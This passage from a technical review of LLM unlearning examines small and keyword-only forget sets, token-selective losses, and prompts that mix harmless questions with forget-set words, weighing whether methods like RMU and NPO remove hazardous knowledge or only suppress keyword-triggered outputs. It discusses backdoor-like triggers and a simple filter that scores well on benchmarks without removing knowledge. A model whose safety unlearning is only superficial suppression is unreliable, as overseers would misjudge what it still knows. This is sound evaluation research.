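The privacy scores are too unstable to support any conclusion about subset size. For RMU with texts selected using Min-K% Prob, privacy leakage improved from −29.17 with 10% of the novels to −0.12, almost the ideal value, with 5%. For NPO, it worsened from −0.24 with 10% to −32.90 with 5%.

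On the news articles, the coreset effect partly breaks down, as these figures from Pal and colleagues show:

| Model | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.29 | 62.93 | −98.71 | 54.31 |
| Retrained model | 20.75 | 33.32 | 0.00 | 53.79 |
| RMU, full forget set | 21.00 | 54.68 | 1.80 | 44.75 |
| RMU, random 10% | 29.97 ± 2.50 | 18.85 ± 21.99 | −38.87 ± 2.78 | 50.23 ± 1.67 |
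| RMU, random 5% | 20.15 ± 7.50 | 12.95 ± 17.17 | −16.42 ± 18.70 | 40.93 ± 4.32 |
| NPO, full forget set | 0.00 | 47.96 | 107.40 | 37.86 |
| NPO, random 10% | 20.54 ± 1.71 | 42.30 ± 1.26 | −99.58 ± 0.14 | 38.54 ± 0.61 |
| NPO, random 5% | 7.36 ± 0.79 | 34.28 ± 1.92 | −76.38 ± 7.46 | 32.75 ± 1.75 |

When RMU is run with a random 5% of the forget set, the standard deviation of its knowledge score is larger than the mean, even though the score can't be negative. Two runs scoring about 32 and three scoring zero would produce roughly these figures, and the mean would then not be close to any of the five models' scores. When the 5% was selected with GraNd, Moderate or Min-K% Prob, the score was between 49 and 53, which is close to the score with the full forget set and far above the retrained model's.

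With a random 10% of the forget set, NPO matched the retrained model almost exactly on verbatim memorisation. But its privacy leakage was −99.58, no better than before unlearning, so the articles still looked just as much like training data. With the full set, the score was 107.40, far past the ideal in the other direction. The NPO subset runs used only about a twentieth as many training examples as the full run, counting repeats, so the difference may come from shorter training rather than fewer documents.

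### Other experiments with smaller or different forget sets

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied the same question in *UPCORE* at about the same time, but they wanted to protect utility and removed much less of the forget set. They had noticed that unlearning damages a model more when the hidden states of the forget-set questions are widely scattered. Before unlearning, their method drops outlying questions, which it finds with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to isolate. They dropped 10% of the questions in their main experiments and up to 50% in a further test.

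With gradient ascent on short factual questions grouped by topic, utility fell from 0.433 to 0.182 with the complete forget set, to 0.350 with the outliers removed, and to 0.211 with a random subset of the same size as the set without outliers. Word overlap between the model's outputs and the answers to be forgotten was below 0.02 in all three cases. As in the NPO runs on WMDP, removing the outliers preserved more utility and made no difference to forgetting.

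Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, found much the same when the developer doesn't know what the forget set is. They mixed 100 Harry Potter samples from MUSE into about 15,000 unrelated instructions and answers. Each selection method received ten of the samples and had to find the rest. They set a similar task with biology questions from WMDP. The selection methods differed greatly in accuracy. With Qwen 2.5 3B, an earlier method called RASLIK found only about 16% of the missing Harry Potter samples, so most of its forget set came from the unrelated material. Yet for each of the four unlearning algorithms, average forget quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.012 between selection methods.

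This is the closest thing to a later replication, but it is weak. The forget-quality score inverts the harmonic mean of word overlap and answer probability. That mean is close to zero if either part is, so a model that gives the old answers a tiny probability gets a nearly perfect score, whatever it writes. Some models were also badly damaged. One algorithm, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, scored 0.99 or more on forgetting but only 0.105 to 0.460 on utility. Almost any forget set will seem sufficient if the model has largely stopped working.

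In other settings, the size of the forget set matters a good deal. *RapidUn* (2025) tests the removal of a planted trigger from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and every method improved as the number of forget examples rose from 10 to 80. The experiment held the other training settings fixed. If those included the number of passes over the data, the larger sets also meant more training, which may explain part of the improvement. Matching the total number of example presentations across set sizes avoids this problem.

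Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tried to stop six models from reciting 50 songs and books. They counted the passages for which a model gave the true next 100 characters a probability of at least 0.001. A simplified version of NPO reduced this count by only about 21% on average when the forget set came from text searches in training corpora, but by 99.4% when it consisted of the test passages themselves. The choice of algorithm mattered just as much, since unlearning with one collection of retrieved texts reduced the count in three of the models by 10.5% with simplified NPO and by 98.2% with another method, UNDIAL. Jha and colleagues didn't match the sizes of their forget sets, so part of the gap between retrieved texts and test passages may be due to different amounts of training.

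### Redundant documents or an easy test

Pal and colleagues suspect that the forget documents are correlated, so a few can stand in for the rest. They add that the effect might shrink considerably if the documents were independent and identically distributed. But the effect ought to shrink when the documents have little in common, which independent sampling does not guarantee. Documents drawn independently from the literature on one subject would still share vocabulary and facts, so a random subset would represent them well. TOFU's invented authors would make a better test, because one could unlearn a few of them and ask the model about the others.

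Redundancy in the forget set would explain the coreset effect without any suppression. If 600 reviews of the Harry Potter novels repeated the same 50 facts, thirty of the reviews would contain nearly all of those facts, and a method that truly erased whatever it saw would erase them. But it is hard to believe that six biomedical articles cover most of what an exam with 1,273 questions tests. Even the 5% subsets contain only about 14% of the topic words in the full set.

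*Behemoth* (2026) casts some doubt on a looser kind of redundancy, in which facts are so closely linked that erasing one disturbs the others. It trains a model on invented subjects with two attributes that always agree, so either one determines the other. Changing the first attribute did not reliably change the second. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment replaced facts rather than unlearning them.

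The benchmark may also be easy, since six articles may be enough to teach a model to break down whenever biology comes up. One could test this by comparing UE on questions whose answers appear in the chosen documents with UE on the rest. UE would be much higher on the first group if unlearning erased only the content of those documents, but similar on both if the model were reacting to the subject. Pal and colleagues report only averages over all the questions, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

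### A change that spreads over the topic

Patil and colleagues tested their models on facts they had left out of unlearning. Before unlearning, the model answered these questions perfectly. Afterwards, word overlap with the right answers was 0.053 for gradient ascent and 0.231 for NPO, and it was just as low when the omitted questions were chosen at random. Each question asks for its own one-word answer, so content repeated across questions is unlikely to explain the result. However, the model had still seen 90% of the topic's questions during unlearning. The damage also went well beyond the topic. With gradient ascent, overlap fell from 0.820 to 0.190 on related questions outside the forget set, and from 0.872 to 0.528 on general world facts.

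When Jha and colleagues applied UNDIAL with the test passages as the forget set, the three models lost all the requested passages and also 84.1% of the passages from songs and books that nobody had asked to suppress. General damage can't account for this, because average accuracy on tests of general ability didn't fall, and accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by only 2.6 percentage points. The models seem to have become worse at reciting memorised text of any kind. Jha and colleagues suspect instead that the loss spread because the works share phrases and sources in the training data.

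In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) describe a mechanism that could make unlearning spread in this way. They computed the principal components of a model's internal activations on the forget set, which are the directions in which those activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on the retain set. These directions correspond to the subject's general vocabulary and very common English words, while weaker ones respond to specialised content. The four existing unlearning methods they analysed made 33% to 41% of their measured weight change in the top 50 directions. Nearly every document on a subject would involve these general directions, so a few documents should be enough to find them.

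Unlearning does not always spread beyond the claims used for training. According to *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearning one set of claims from a scientific paper made models fail on a second set for some papers but not for others. The pattern was similar across all the algorithms and forget sets tested, so whether unlearning spreads seems to depend on the paper.

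Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, unlearned 100 facts about relationships between Harry Potter characters, such as that Ron and Ginny are siblings. After NPO without a retain loss, Qwen3.5-27B still gave its old answers to 89% of questions about nearby facts. Unlearning had a much larger effect on supporting facts, such as who Ron's and Ginny's parents are, from which one could infer the targets. A score for how far these chains of inference had weakened, where 1 means completely broken, reached 0.794. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, the score was −0.168, which means the model had on average become more confident of the supporting facts. Adding selected supporting facts to the forget set raised the scores from 0.794 to 0.926 and from −0.168 to 0.337. The developer's choice of texts therefore matters when the test is whether someone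 can infer the fact.

### Why data efficiency does not prove suppression

A change that spreads from a few documents could still be removal. If many facts depend on a shared representation, destroying it might make all of them unrecoverable, and six documents might be enough to locate it. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) treats the forget set as an approximation of a whole domain, not as a list of things to delete. On that view, the coreset effect is successful generalisation. Telling removal from suppression requires looking for the knowledge in the unlearned model, but the coreset experiments mostly measure whether the model answers questions. Models with equal scores can also differ, since some that were unlearned with a small subset regain the knowledge faster in later fine-tuning.

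The coreset effect is much stronger evidence against the idea that these methods undo the influence of particular documents. In *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025), the developer deletes texts from the training data and then trains a new model. Because the remaining texts contain much of the same information, simple deletion often leaves enough for the new model to learn the unwanted domain again. Selecting which texts to delete also helps there, reducing the number of deletions quadratically compared with random choice.

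Suppose a developer must remove 30 of the 600 WMDP biology articles. A model retrained without them would still learn from the other 570 and would probably answer the biology questions about as well as before. RMU applied to the same 30 articles lowers the model's accuracy on the whole subject almost to chance. This may be useful for suppressing dangerous biology, but the resulting model is very different from one retrained without those 30 articles.

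## Unlearning with keywords alone

If a few documents can replace the full set of 600, a few words from each document may be able to replace its full text. Pal and colleagues tested this by reducing the biology documents to their topic words before unlearning.

### Deleting everything but the topic words

They asked o1, a language model from OpenAI, to mark every word in the documents that related to chemistry, biology or disease. They then kept only the marked words, in their original order, to produce a keyword-only forget set. The same treatment would turn "Hermione lent Ron her notes the night before the Potions exam" into "Hermione Ron Potions", which shows what the sentence is about but not what happened.

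Pal and colleagues ran RMU on these lists for 300 passes. UE rose most of the way from the original model's score to the level they had achieved with the intact documents, and the pattern was much the same at every subset size. The resulting model also broke down on ordinary prose. In one case, it continued the opening of a passage from the original forget set with little more than "were" and "and", separated by commas. The forget texts in its training contained no complete sentences, so what it learned from word lists carried over to grammatical text.

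This result is evidence against the idea that RMU erases the particular facts stated in its documents, because a list of terms states hardly any. RMU could still erase knowledge without full sentences. It acts on hidden states, and "Hermione Ron Potions" may be enough to activate much of what the model associates with those words. If RMU corrupts the hidden states, those associations might be lost too. The experiment can't rule this out, since it measured only the model's outputs.

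RMU's loss also gives reason to expect that keywords account for most of the unlearning effect, because its retain term does little to prevent changes on words that are rare in the retain set.

The amount of training complicates the comparison. The runs with intact documents had 600 presentations each. If a stripped document still counts as one example, 300 passes over the 30 documents of a 5% subset make 9,000 presentations, or 15 times as many. For a 10% subset, the factor is 30. The stripped documents are shorter, but RMU averages its loss over the tokens in a text, so a short text has as much influence on training as a long one. The keywords therefore produced most of the effect, but with far more training than the full documents needed. A gap remained despite the extra training, which suggests that the deleted words contribute something. Perhaps the hidden states in a bare list of terms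 differ from those in a fully worded exam question, so the change made on the lists transfers imperfectly to the questions.

### What the vocabulary of a subset can tell

Pal and colleagues also counted how many of the full forget set's keywords a random subset contains. If K_c is the set of keywords in the subset and K_f the set of keywords in all the documents, their measure is

$$\frac{|K_c \cap K_f|}{|K_f|}$$

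This is the source of the figure of about 14% for a 5% subset. The paper suggests that this surplus of keywords over documents helps explain why small subsets work. But any kind of word would show a surplus, because vocabulary grows more slowly than text. For example, a random 5% of a novel's pages will contain well over 5% of its distinct words.

The 14% looks at first like bad news for a literal keyword lookup, in which the model learns a list of words and fails whenever one of them appears. About 86% of the keywords never occur in the subset, and yet the model does as badly on the exam as one unlearned with all 600 documents. However, the measure counts distinct words and ignores how often each one occurs. The chance that a random 5% of the documents includes a word found in d documents is roughly

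$$1 - 0.95^{d}$$

A random 5% subset of the 600 documents has a 5% chance of including a word that occurs in only one document, and about a 95% chance of including a word that occurs in 60. Suppose that nine tenths of the keywords occurred in one document each and the rest in 60 each. The subset would then contain, on average, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of the keywords, including nearly all the common ones. These proportions are invented, but in real vocabularies, too, a few words are common and most are rare. Thirty random pages of the Harry Potter novels would miss most of the spells and minor characters but would almost certainly mention Harry, Ron, Hermione and Hogwarts.

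A four-option multiple-choice question usually contains several topic words, and a lookup needs to match only one of them. The 14% is therefore compatible with a lookup based on common words, but it rules out one that depends on the rare names in a question having appeared in the forget set. A more direct test would sort the exam questions by whether they contain any keyword from the subset and compare UE between the groups. Even then, a model might react to an unfamiliar spell because the spell's hidden state resembles those of spells in the forget set, which would be closer to recognising the topic than to looking up words.

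### Masked, reworded and garbled forget sets

Wang and colleagues tested the same question in the opposite way, by damaging the forget sets with changes to the wording while trying to keep the meaning. The table gives their results for RMU on Zephyr. For the last row, a language model reworded the documents while favouring certain word choices, which leaves a statistical watermark in the text. The last column gives the overlap between the topic words in each version and those in the clean text, calculated as the number found in both divided by the number found in either.

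| Forget set | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Accuracy on MMLU | Topic words shared with clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 63.9% | 58.1% | – |
| Clean | 32.3% | 56.9% | 100% |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8% | 56.3% | 89.4% |
| Reworded | 31.4% | 56.8% | 94.5% |
| Reworded with watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% | 92.3% |

The reworded text kept almost all of the topic vocabulary along with the meaning, as the last column shows, which is the objection to Wang and colleagues' conclusion about deep semantic cues. Separating the effects of vocabulary and meaning would require one version that keeps the meaning without the vocabulary, using phrases like "the boy with the scar" and "his boarding school", and another that keeps the vocabulary in scrambled or false sentences.

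One of their own experiments comes close to the second version. They had a language model extract the topic words, using the same instructions as Pal and colleagues, and ran RMU on those words alone. Accuracy on WMDP fell about as far as with the full text, whether the words came from clean, masked, reworded or watermarked documents. This result is stronger than Pal and colleagues' and is hard to reconcile with the claim about deep semantics, if "deep semantics" means the meaning of sentences. If it means only that words with biological meanings matter, the claim hardly differs from the keyword account.

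At the strongest watermark setting, the reworded text becomes ungrammatical and vague, with filler such as "other stuff" in place of specifics. RMU on this text still lowered accuracy to 37.6%, a drop 83% as large as with clean text, and the proportion for NPO was almost the same. Much of the factual detail in the documents could therefore be removed with little effect on the score.

Wang and colleagues also ran NPO on reworded Harry Potter novels. The model's verbatim memorisation of the original novels still fell from 99.80 to 0.06. Unlearning with the original text moved privacy leakage from −57.50 to −42.07, but the reworded text moved it only to −53.43. Wang and colleagues describe this as strong suppression, which the figures do not support. The privacy score is too unstable for the exact numbers to mean much, but the results look more like a reaction to Harry Potter text than a loss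 of the novels.

### What overlapping errors mean

Wang and colleagues also argue that the damaged forget sets remove the same knowledge as the clean one because the unlearned models get mostly the same WMDP questions wrong. They measured the overlap between two models' errors as the number of questions both missed divided by the number at least one missed. For every damaged forget set, the overlap with the model unlearned on clean text was above 93%.

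Some overlap would arise by chance, because both models get most questions wrong. If two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ made their mistakes independently, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{e_1 e_2}{e_1 + e_2 - e_1 e_2}$$

If the models' errors were independent, error rates of 67.7% for clean text and 68.6% for reworded text would give an overlap of about 52%. The observed overlap of 93% is far higher, so the models do behave alike.

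But an overlap of 93% is too high to result from a shared loss of knowledge alone. Suppose both models had lost the answers to exactly the same questions and now guessed at random among the four options. An accuracy of 32.3% would mean that each model had retained about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. On a guessed question, both models would be wrong with probability 9/16 and at least one would be wrong with probability 15/16, which gives an overlap of 60%. For the overlap to reach 93%, the models must also tend to get the same guesses wrong, as they would if, for example, both chose option B on every question they could not answer. Two models with that default would have similar error sets even if unlearning had affected their knowledge in different ways. A useful comparison would be the overlap between two models unlearned on the same clean text with different random seeds.

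### The missing controls

None of these experiments shows that it matters whether the words are keywords. Testing that would require a comparison with the same number of words drawn at random from the same documents. The closest evidence comes from random masking. Wang and colleagues masked up to 90% of the tokens, and unlearning got worse beyond about 30%. This suggests that topic words contribute more than arbitrary words. However, the masked texts had asterisks in place of the missing words, and nothing indicates that the model was trained on them for anything like 300 passes.

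A fair comparison also needs the same number of tokens and training passes. One could cut the intact documents to the length of the keyword lists and train on each for 300 passes. If the shortened documents worked as well as the keyword lists, the experiment would show only that RMU needs little text, which the coreset effect already made likely.

The most informative control would use topic words unrelated to the tested facts. For example, a developer could unlearn Harry Potter with a list of Quidditch terms and then ask about Horcruxes. If the method erases the facts connected with its training words, the model's answers about Horcruxes should stay mostly the same, whereas a model that reacts to the wizarding world in general would fail those questions too. The existing keyword lists probably contain many such unrelated words, because the instructions to o1 covered all of chemistry, biology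 and disease, not just the hazardous parts that WMDP tests.

### Applying the forget loss to selected words

Several groups have since built methods on the idea that only some words in a forget text matter, mainly to protect the model's utility. In these methods, the model still receives the full text, but the forget loss applies only or mainly to selected tokens. A keyword-only forget set omits the other words entirely.

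Most token-selective methods target the words that state the fact to be unlearned, while Pal and colleagues' instructions would also pick out words that identify the subject. For example, one TOFU answer states that the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim wrote mostly in the genre "Love Inspired". Her name identifies the subject, and "Love Inspired" is the fact to be unlearned.

In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) find such words with two assistant models, typically one trained on all the data and one on the retain set alone. If the two give a token very different probabilities, it presumably carries information from the forget set. The method then applies gradient ascent to that token and to the two on either side of it. The best results came from very simple assistants, n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it and don't otherwise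 model meaning.

On the news version of MUSE, this reduced the knowledge score for the forgotten articles from 0.64 to 0.01, but it also reduced the score for the retained articles from 0.55 to 0.20. Accuracy on MMLU was 0.26, about what guessing would give. The damage was less severe on TOFU, where the model answered questions about retained authors fluently. But when asked for the name of a forgotten author, it produced a row of capital S's, so even with carefully chosen words, the method did not make the model resemble one that had never read about the author.

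Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, had ChatGPT divide each answer into unwanted words and general words. They also tried using a small model, DistilBERT, to predict each word from the others, and counted the words it predicted correctly as general. When they applied NPO to the unwanted words alone, the unlearned model also became worse at predicting the general words. Utility on TOFU fell by 74%, compared with about 86% for ordinary NPO.

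Training on only the words that the loss selects also changes the model's predictions for other words, because the same weights process every word. Training can also lower an unwanted word's probability by raising the logits of all the other words. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loss that keeps the general words probable and replaced NPO with a loss that lowers the unwanted word's own logit. On the Harry Potter novels, utility was 69.40 before unlearning, 40.20 after unlearning with this method, and 10.57 after NPO with the same retain loss.

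### Selecting words without a second model

Other methods take the selection from the model that is to be unlearned. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by the entropy of the model's prediction at that point:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens v. If the model gives "of" a probability of 0.98 and one alternative the rest, H is about 0.1. If it divides its probability evenly among eight names, H is about 2.1. A high value indicates that many continuations are plausible, as they usually are where a sentence supplies a new fact.

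Entropy separated the answer words from other words better than the other rules Koh and colleagues tested, even though a model is no longer uncertain about a fact it has memorised. Before unlearning, the TOFU model gave the answer words an average probability of 0.957. The other rules, which include selecting all nouns or all named entities, often pick words that only repeat the question, such as the author's name.

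Koh and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the answer words with those in the retrained model. When the task was to forget 20 authors, the average was 0.415 both in the retrained model and after entropy weighting, compared with 0.568 after NPO and 0.647 after the named-entity rule. Equal averages can conceal differences on individual words, but the match is some evidence that entropy weighting resembles retraining in this respect. Its advantage largely disappeared on WMDP. Entropy weighting and the named-entity rule both lowered accuracy on biology to 36.45%, and NPO lowered it to 37.31%. All three also lowered the model's MMLU score by about ten points.

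*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) adds a second signal to deal with memorised facts. The method masks the nouns in the question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. A large change means the token depends on what the question is about. The score weights this signal at 0.7 and entropy at 0.3, and the forget loss applies only to the top-scoring 20% of tokens.

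On TOFU, restricting NPO to selected tokens lowered a measure of how readily Llama-2-7B completes the forgotten answers word for word from 0.214 to 0.082. The same measure for retained answers rose from 0.471 to 0.658. Selecting 10% of the tokens left some answers recoverable, while selecting 60% was worse than selecting 20% for both forgetting and retention. On WMDP, applying RMU to the selected fifth of tokens worked about as well as applying it to all of them. Biology accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 36.3% using all tokens, and MMLU accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 50.3%. Wu and Zhou did not test whether further training or probing brings the knowledge back, and they acknowledge that traces may remain.

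*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives rewards for them. When asked for the title of Stephen King's first published novel, the model loses a point for the token "Carrie" and gains one for words of refusal. The rest of the sentence does not affect the reward. A further term spreads the probability at that position over many candidates, because the original model's predictions were much less concentrated when it was asked about invented facts it had never seen. This brings the prediction closer to that of a model that doesn't know the answer, but rewarding refusal also teaches a behaviour that ignorance alone would not produce.

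Xu and colleagues found that unlearning shifts a model's predictions mainly at the tokens that express the fact. Zhou and colleagues found that it also harms predictions of general words. These findings are compatible, since the shift can be large at the fact's tokens and small but still harmful elsewhere. The shift should also be somewhat concentrated even when the method doesn't select tokens, because gradient ascent and NPO produce only small gradients on predictable words.

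### A test with the right words given in advance

All these methods must estimate which words matter, so a poor result could come from a bad estimate. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) removed that uncertainty in one experiment by supplying labels for the answer words in TOFU. They compared these with labels from their own method, which learns a weight for each token during unlearning and gives high weights to tokens that can be suppressed without conflicting with the retain loss.

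They also varied the loss. Besides plain gradient ascent, they used a saturated version,

$$\ell = p^{\beta}\log p$$

which has its minimum at p = e^(−1/β). With β = 0.2, for example, that is a probability of about 0.007, and the loss gives no reason to go lower. The table shows the results for a model with 1 billion parameters. A language model judged the answers to reworded questions, and the net score is forgetting minus damage to the retained facts.

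| Selected words | Loss | Forgetting | Damage | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Supplied labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| Supplied labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| Learned weights | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Learned weights | Saturated | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| Learned weights | Saturated, adjusted to the weights | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

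In Yüce and colleagues' results, the labels mattered nearly as much as the loss. Adding labels to the saturated loss raised the net score from 41.5 to 86.2, while keeping the labels and switching from gradient ascent to the saturated loss raised it from 39.5 to 86.2. Yüce and colleagues stress that the right labels are of little use with the wrong loss, since gradient ascent with labels did slightly worse than the saturated loss without them. Each result comes from a single run, but differences of more than 40 points are unlikely to be noise.

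Unlearning applied only to the answer words is therefore enough to produce most of the forgetting this test can measure. But selecting words isn't necessary, since in a larger model RMU with carefully chosen settings reached a net score of 85.9 without selecting any, compared with 91.7 for the learned weights.

In the same experiments, a method that applied its loss only to nouns did nearly as well as the learned weights on a measure of exact reproduction, but its net score from the judge was 35.4, against 78.1 for the learned weights. The noun-only method had mostly stopped the model from repeating the original wording.

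### Sufficient for training or a trigger in use

The keyword experiments support the claim that topic words are enough to train the change. This claim doesn't imply that those words trigger the change when someone uses the model, or vice versa. A model trained on complete documents might learn to react to a dozen names, and one trained on a list of names might learn to react to the whole subject, including questions that mention none of them.

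With token-selective methods, the words the loss acts on can differ from the words that trigger a failure. In Xu and colleagues' example, the loss acts on "Carrie", but someone who asks for the title of King's first novel doesn't type that word. If the model now fails, the words of the question must have triggered the failure, even though the loss never acted on them. With RMU and a keyword-only forget set, the training words and the possible triggers are the same, so it is easy to mistake evidence about which words the loss acted on for evidence about which words trigger the failure.

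WMDP can't show whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses outputs triggered by keywords, because its biology questions nearly always contain biological terms. Distinguishing the two requires prompts that separate the keywords from the subject, such as an arithmetic problem about a café called "Hogwarts".

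## Harmless questions that contain words from the forget set

The café called "Hogwarts" makes a good test because ignorance of the Harry Potter novels can't explain a wrong answer. A model not trained on them would treat the name as an unfamiliar word and do the sum. If the original model gets the sum right and the unlearned model gets it wrong, unlearning must have added a reaction to the word. The usual benchmarks can't detect this reaction because they use separate forget and retain questions. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% did this.

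The test gives direct evidence of a trigger but only weak evidence of whether the knowledge survives. A model could have lost every fact about Harry Potter and also learned to break down when a prompt contains the word "Hogwarts".

Dang, Hoang and colleagues, who compare unlearning to a backdoor, study this property as retain-robustness. It is how well an unlearned model still answers questions it ought to answer when those questions contain forget-tokens. Altering a question can also make it easier or harder for any model, so a fair measure subtracts the change in the original model. If A is accuracy, the damage due to unlearning is

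$$\left[A_{\text{unlearned}}(\text{plain}) - A_{\text{unlearned}}(\text{altered})\right] - \left[A_{\text{original}}(\text{plain}) - A_{\text{original}}(\text{altered})\right]$$

### One wrong answer replaced

Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19, because the term occurs often in the forget texts. They left out 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct.

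The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because a virus is an absurd answer to most of them. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28% on the whole exam and by nearly 30% on college biology. These are evidently percentage points, since Thaker and colleagues describe the result as near-random, and a 28-point drop from the RMU model's starting accuracy of about 57% would leave it at about 29%.

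The drop in virology was smaller, but accuracy there had little room to fall. Li and colleagues report that RMU had already lowered accuracy on the unaltered virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%. A keyword trigger would produce this loss, since such questions are full of words from the forget texts, but so would disruption of the whole topic. The result for the whole examination is more informative because most of its subjects have nothing to do with viruses.

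Thaker and colleagues also tested a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's hidden states during training to make unlearning harder to undo. It scored below chance in every category. The training that made the model fail more reliably on forget texts seems to have also made it fail more readily on other inputs.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *RUBY*, repeated the experiment with more methods and more words, as part of a benchmark called BLUR. They extracted a list of technical terms from the WMDP articles and drew one at random for each question. In one example, which asks for the degree of a field extension in abstract algebra, the right answer is 4, and they replaced the wrong option "2" with "Mpro", the abbreviation for a viral protein. They made a similar set of questions for TOFU.

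The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent. SCRUB is an older method that trains the model to predict differently from the original model on the forget set and similarly on the retain set. "KL" marks an added retain loss that also keeps predictions close to the original model's.

| Method | WMDP model, plain | WMDP model, altered | TOFU model, plain | TOFU model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.82 | 58.45 | 45.03 | 50.28 |
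| NPO | 57.45 | 56.81 | 46.07 | 49.86 |
| NPO with KL | 57.61 | 59.46 | 46.13 | 49.83 |
| SCRUB | 59.61 | 60.23 | 45.57 | 50.21 |
| RMU | 61.01 | 49.67 | – | – |

RMU again lost accuracy, but only 11 points. Thaker and colleagues used a single term that is very common in the forget texts, whereas a list drawn from every article must include many rare ones. The smaller loss is therefore consistent with a trigger that grows stronger the more often a word appears during unlearning. But the experiments differ in other ways, and their scores are not fully comparable, because Hu and colleagues' RMU model scored higher on the plain questions than Li and colleagues' original Zephyr did.

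Performance looks unharmed under the other methods. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make forget-set terms improbable, so the model becomes less likely to choose an option containing one. But on a multiple-choice test the model normally answers with a letter, so the term's own probability shouldn't matter much.

It is also possible that NPO did some damage and the easier questions hid it. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses among four options on the rest. An accuracy of 57.45% means that it knows 43.3% of the answers. If it could now rule out the absurd option and guess among three, its accuracy would rise to

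$$43.3\% + \frac{56.7\%}{3} = 62.2\%$$

NPO scored 56.81% on the altered questions, more than five points below that figure. The TOFU models gained about four to five points, most of what the same calculation predicts for them. This doesn't prove that NPO leaves a trigger, because an author's name may be easier to rule out than a biological term. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the altered questions, so nobody can calculate the damage from their figures, but it must be much smaller than RMU's.

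The loss functions may explain the difference. RMU disturbs hidden states in an early layer, and all later computation depends on them, including the model's choice between A, B, C and D. NPO acts on the probabilities of words in forget texts, so it does not directly target the choice of a letter at the end of an algebra question.

### Two questions at once

Thaker and colleagues also tested a larger change than adding a word to a wrong option. They joined whole questions together, using TOFU's invented authors. One prompt asks for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952, whom the model should have forgotten, and then for the name of an author born in Accra in 1953, whom it should remember. The retrained model gave a vague, incorrect reply to the first question and answered the second correctly, as a successfully unlearned model should.

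A method that trains the model to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused the entire prompt. ECO uses a classifier to recognise forget questions and then corrupts the model's input, but the classifier labelled this prompt harmless, and the model named both authors. The pairing hardly affected plain gradient ascent, but its answers about the retained authors were already worse without it.

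ECO's failure shows that the model still had the knowledge, as expected of a method that doesn't change the model's weights. The pairs are more important for showing a weakness in TOFU's scoring. Its ordinary questions each concern one author, so a method can score well by separating questions about forget-set authors from the rest.

Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's answer for the full name of any forgotten author and, if it finds one, substitutes a refusal. The filter blocked every forget question when the task was to forget 2 or 10 authors, and 99.7% of them when it was to forget 20. The one question it missed gave only the author's last name. The filter did not block any correct answers about retained authors. It suppresses answers by keyword and removes no knowledge from the model, yet it gets nearly perfect accuracy on the benchmark's questions.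 It could still be distinguished from a retrained model, which makes up answers instead of refusing.

The result was similar on WMDP. A simple classifier trained on half of the questions lowered biology accuracy to 31.7% on questions it had not seen, with MMLU at 54.1%. RMU's figures are 31.2% and 57.1%. Since the classifier removes no knowledge, RMU's scores can't be evidence that RMU removes any.

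Hu and colleagues extended the paired questions to other benchmarks. One prompt asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which comes from Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. They took the original model's answer to the second question on its own and measured how much of it the unlearned model reproduced:

| Forget set and method | Harmless question alone | Paired with a forget question |
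|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.311 | 0.142 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.302 | 0.151 |
| Real celebrities, NPO | 0.191 | 0.053 |
| TOFU, gradient ascent | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.523 | 0.299 |

These falls probably exaggerate the effect of unlearning. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the original model's answers change when the questions are paired. In one of their examples, the original model's explanation of Euler's theorem changes almost completely when a biology question comes first, so even it would have scored badly there. The TOFU result for gradient ascent is at least consistent with what Thaker and colleagues found.

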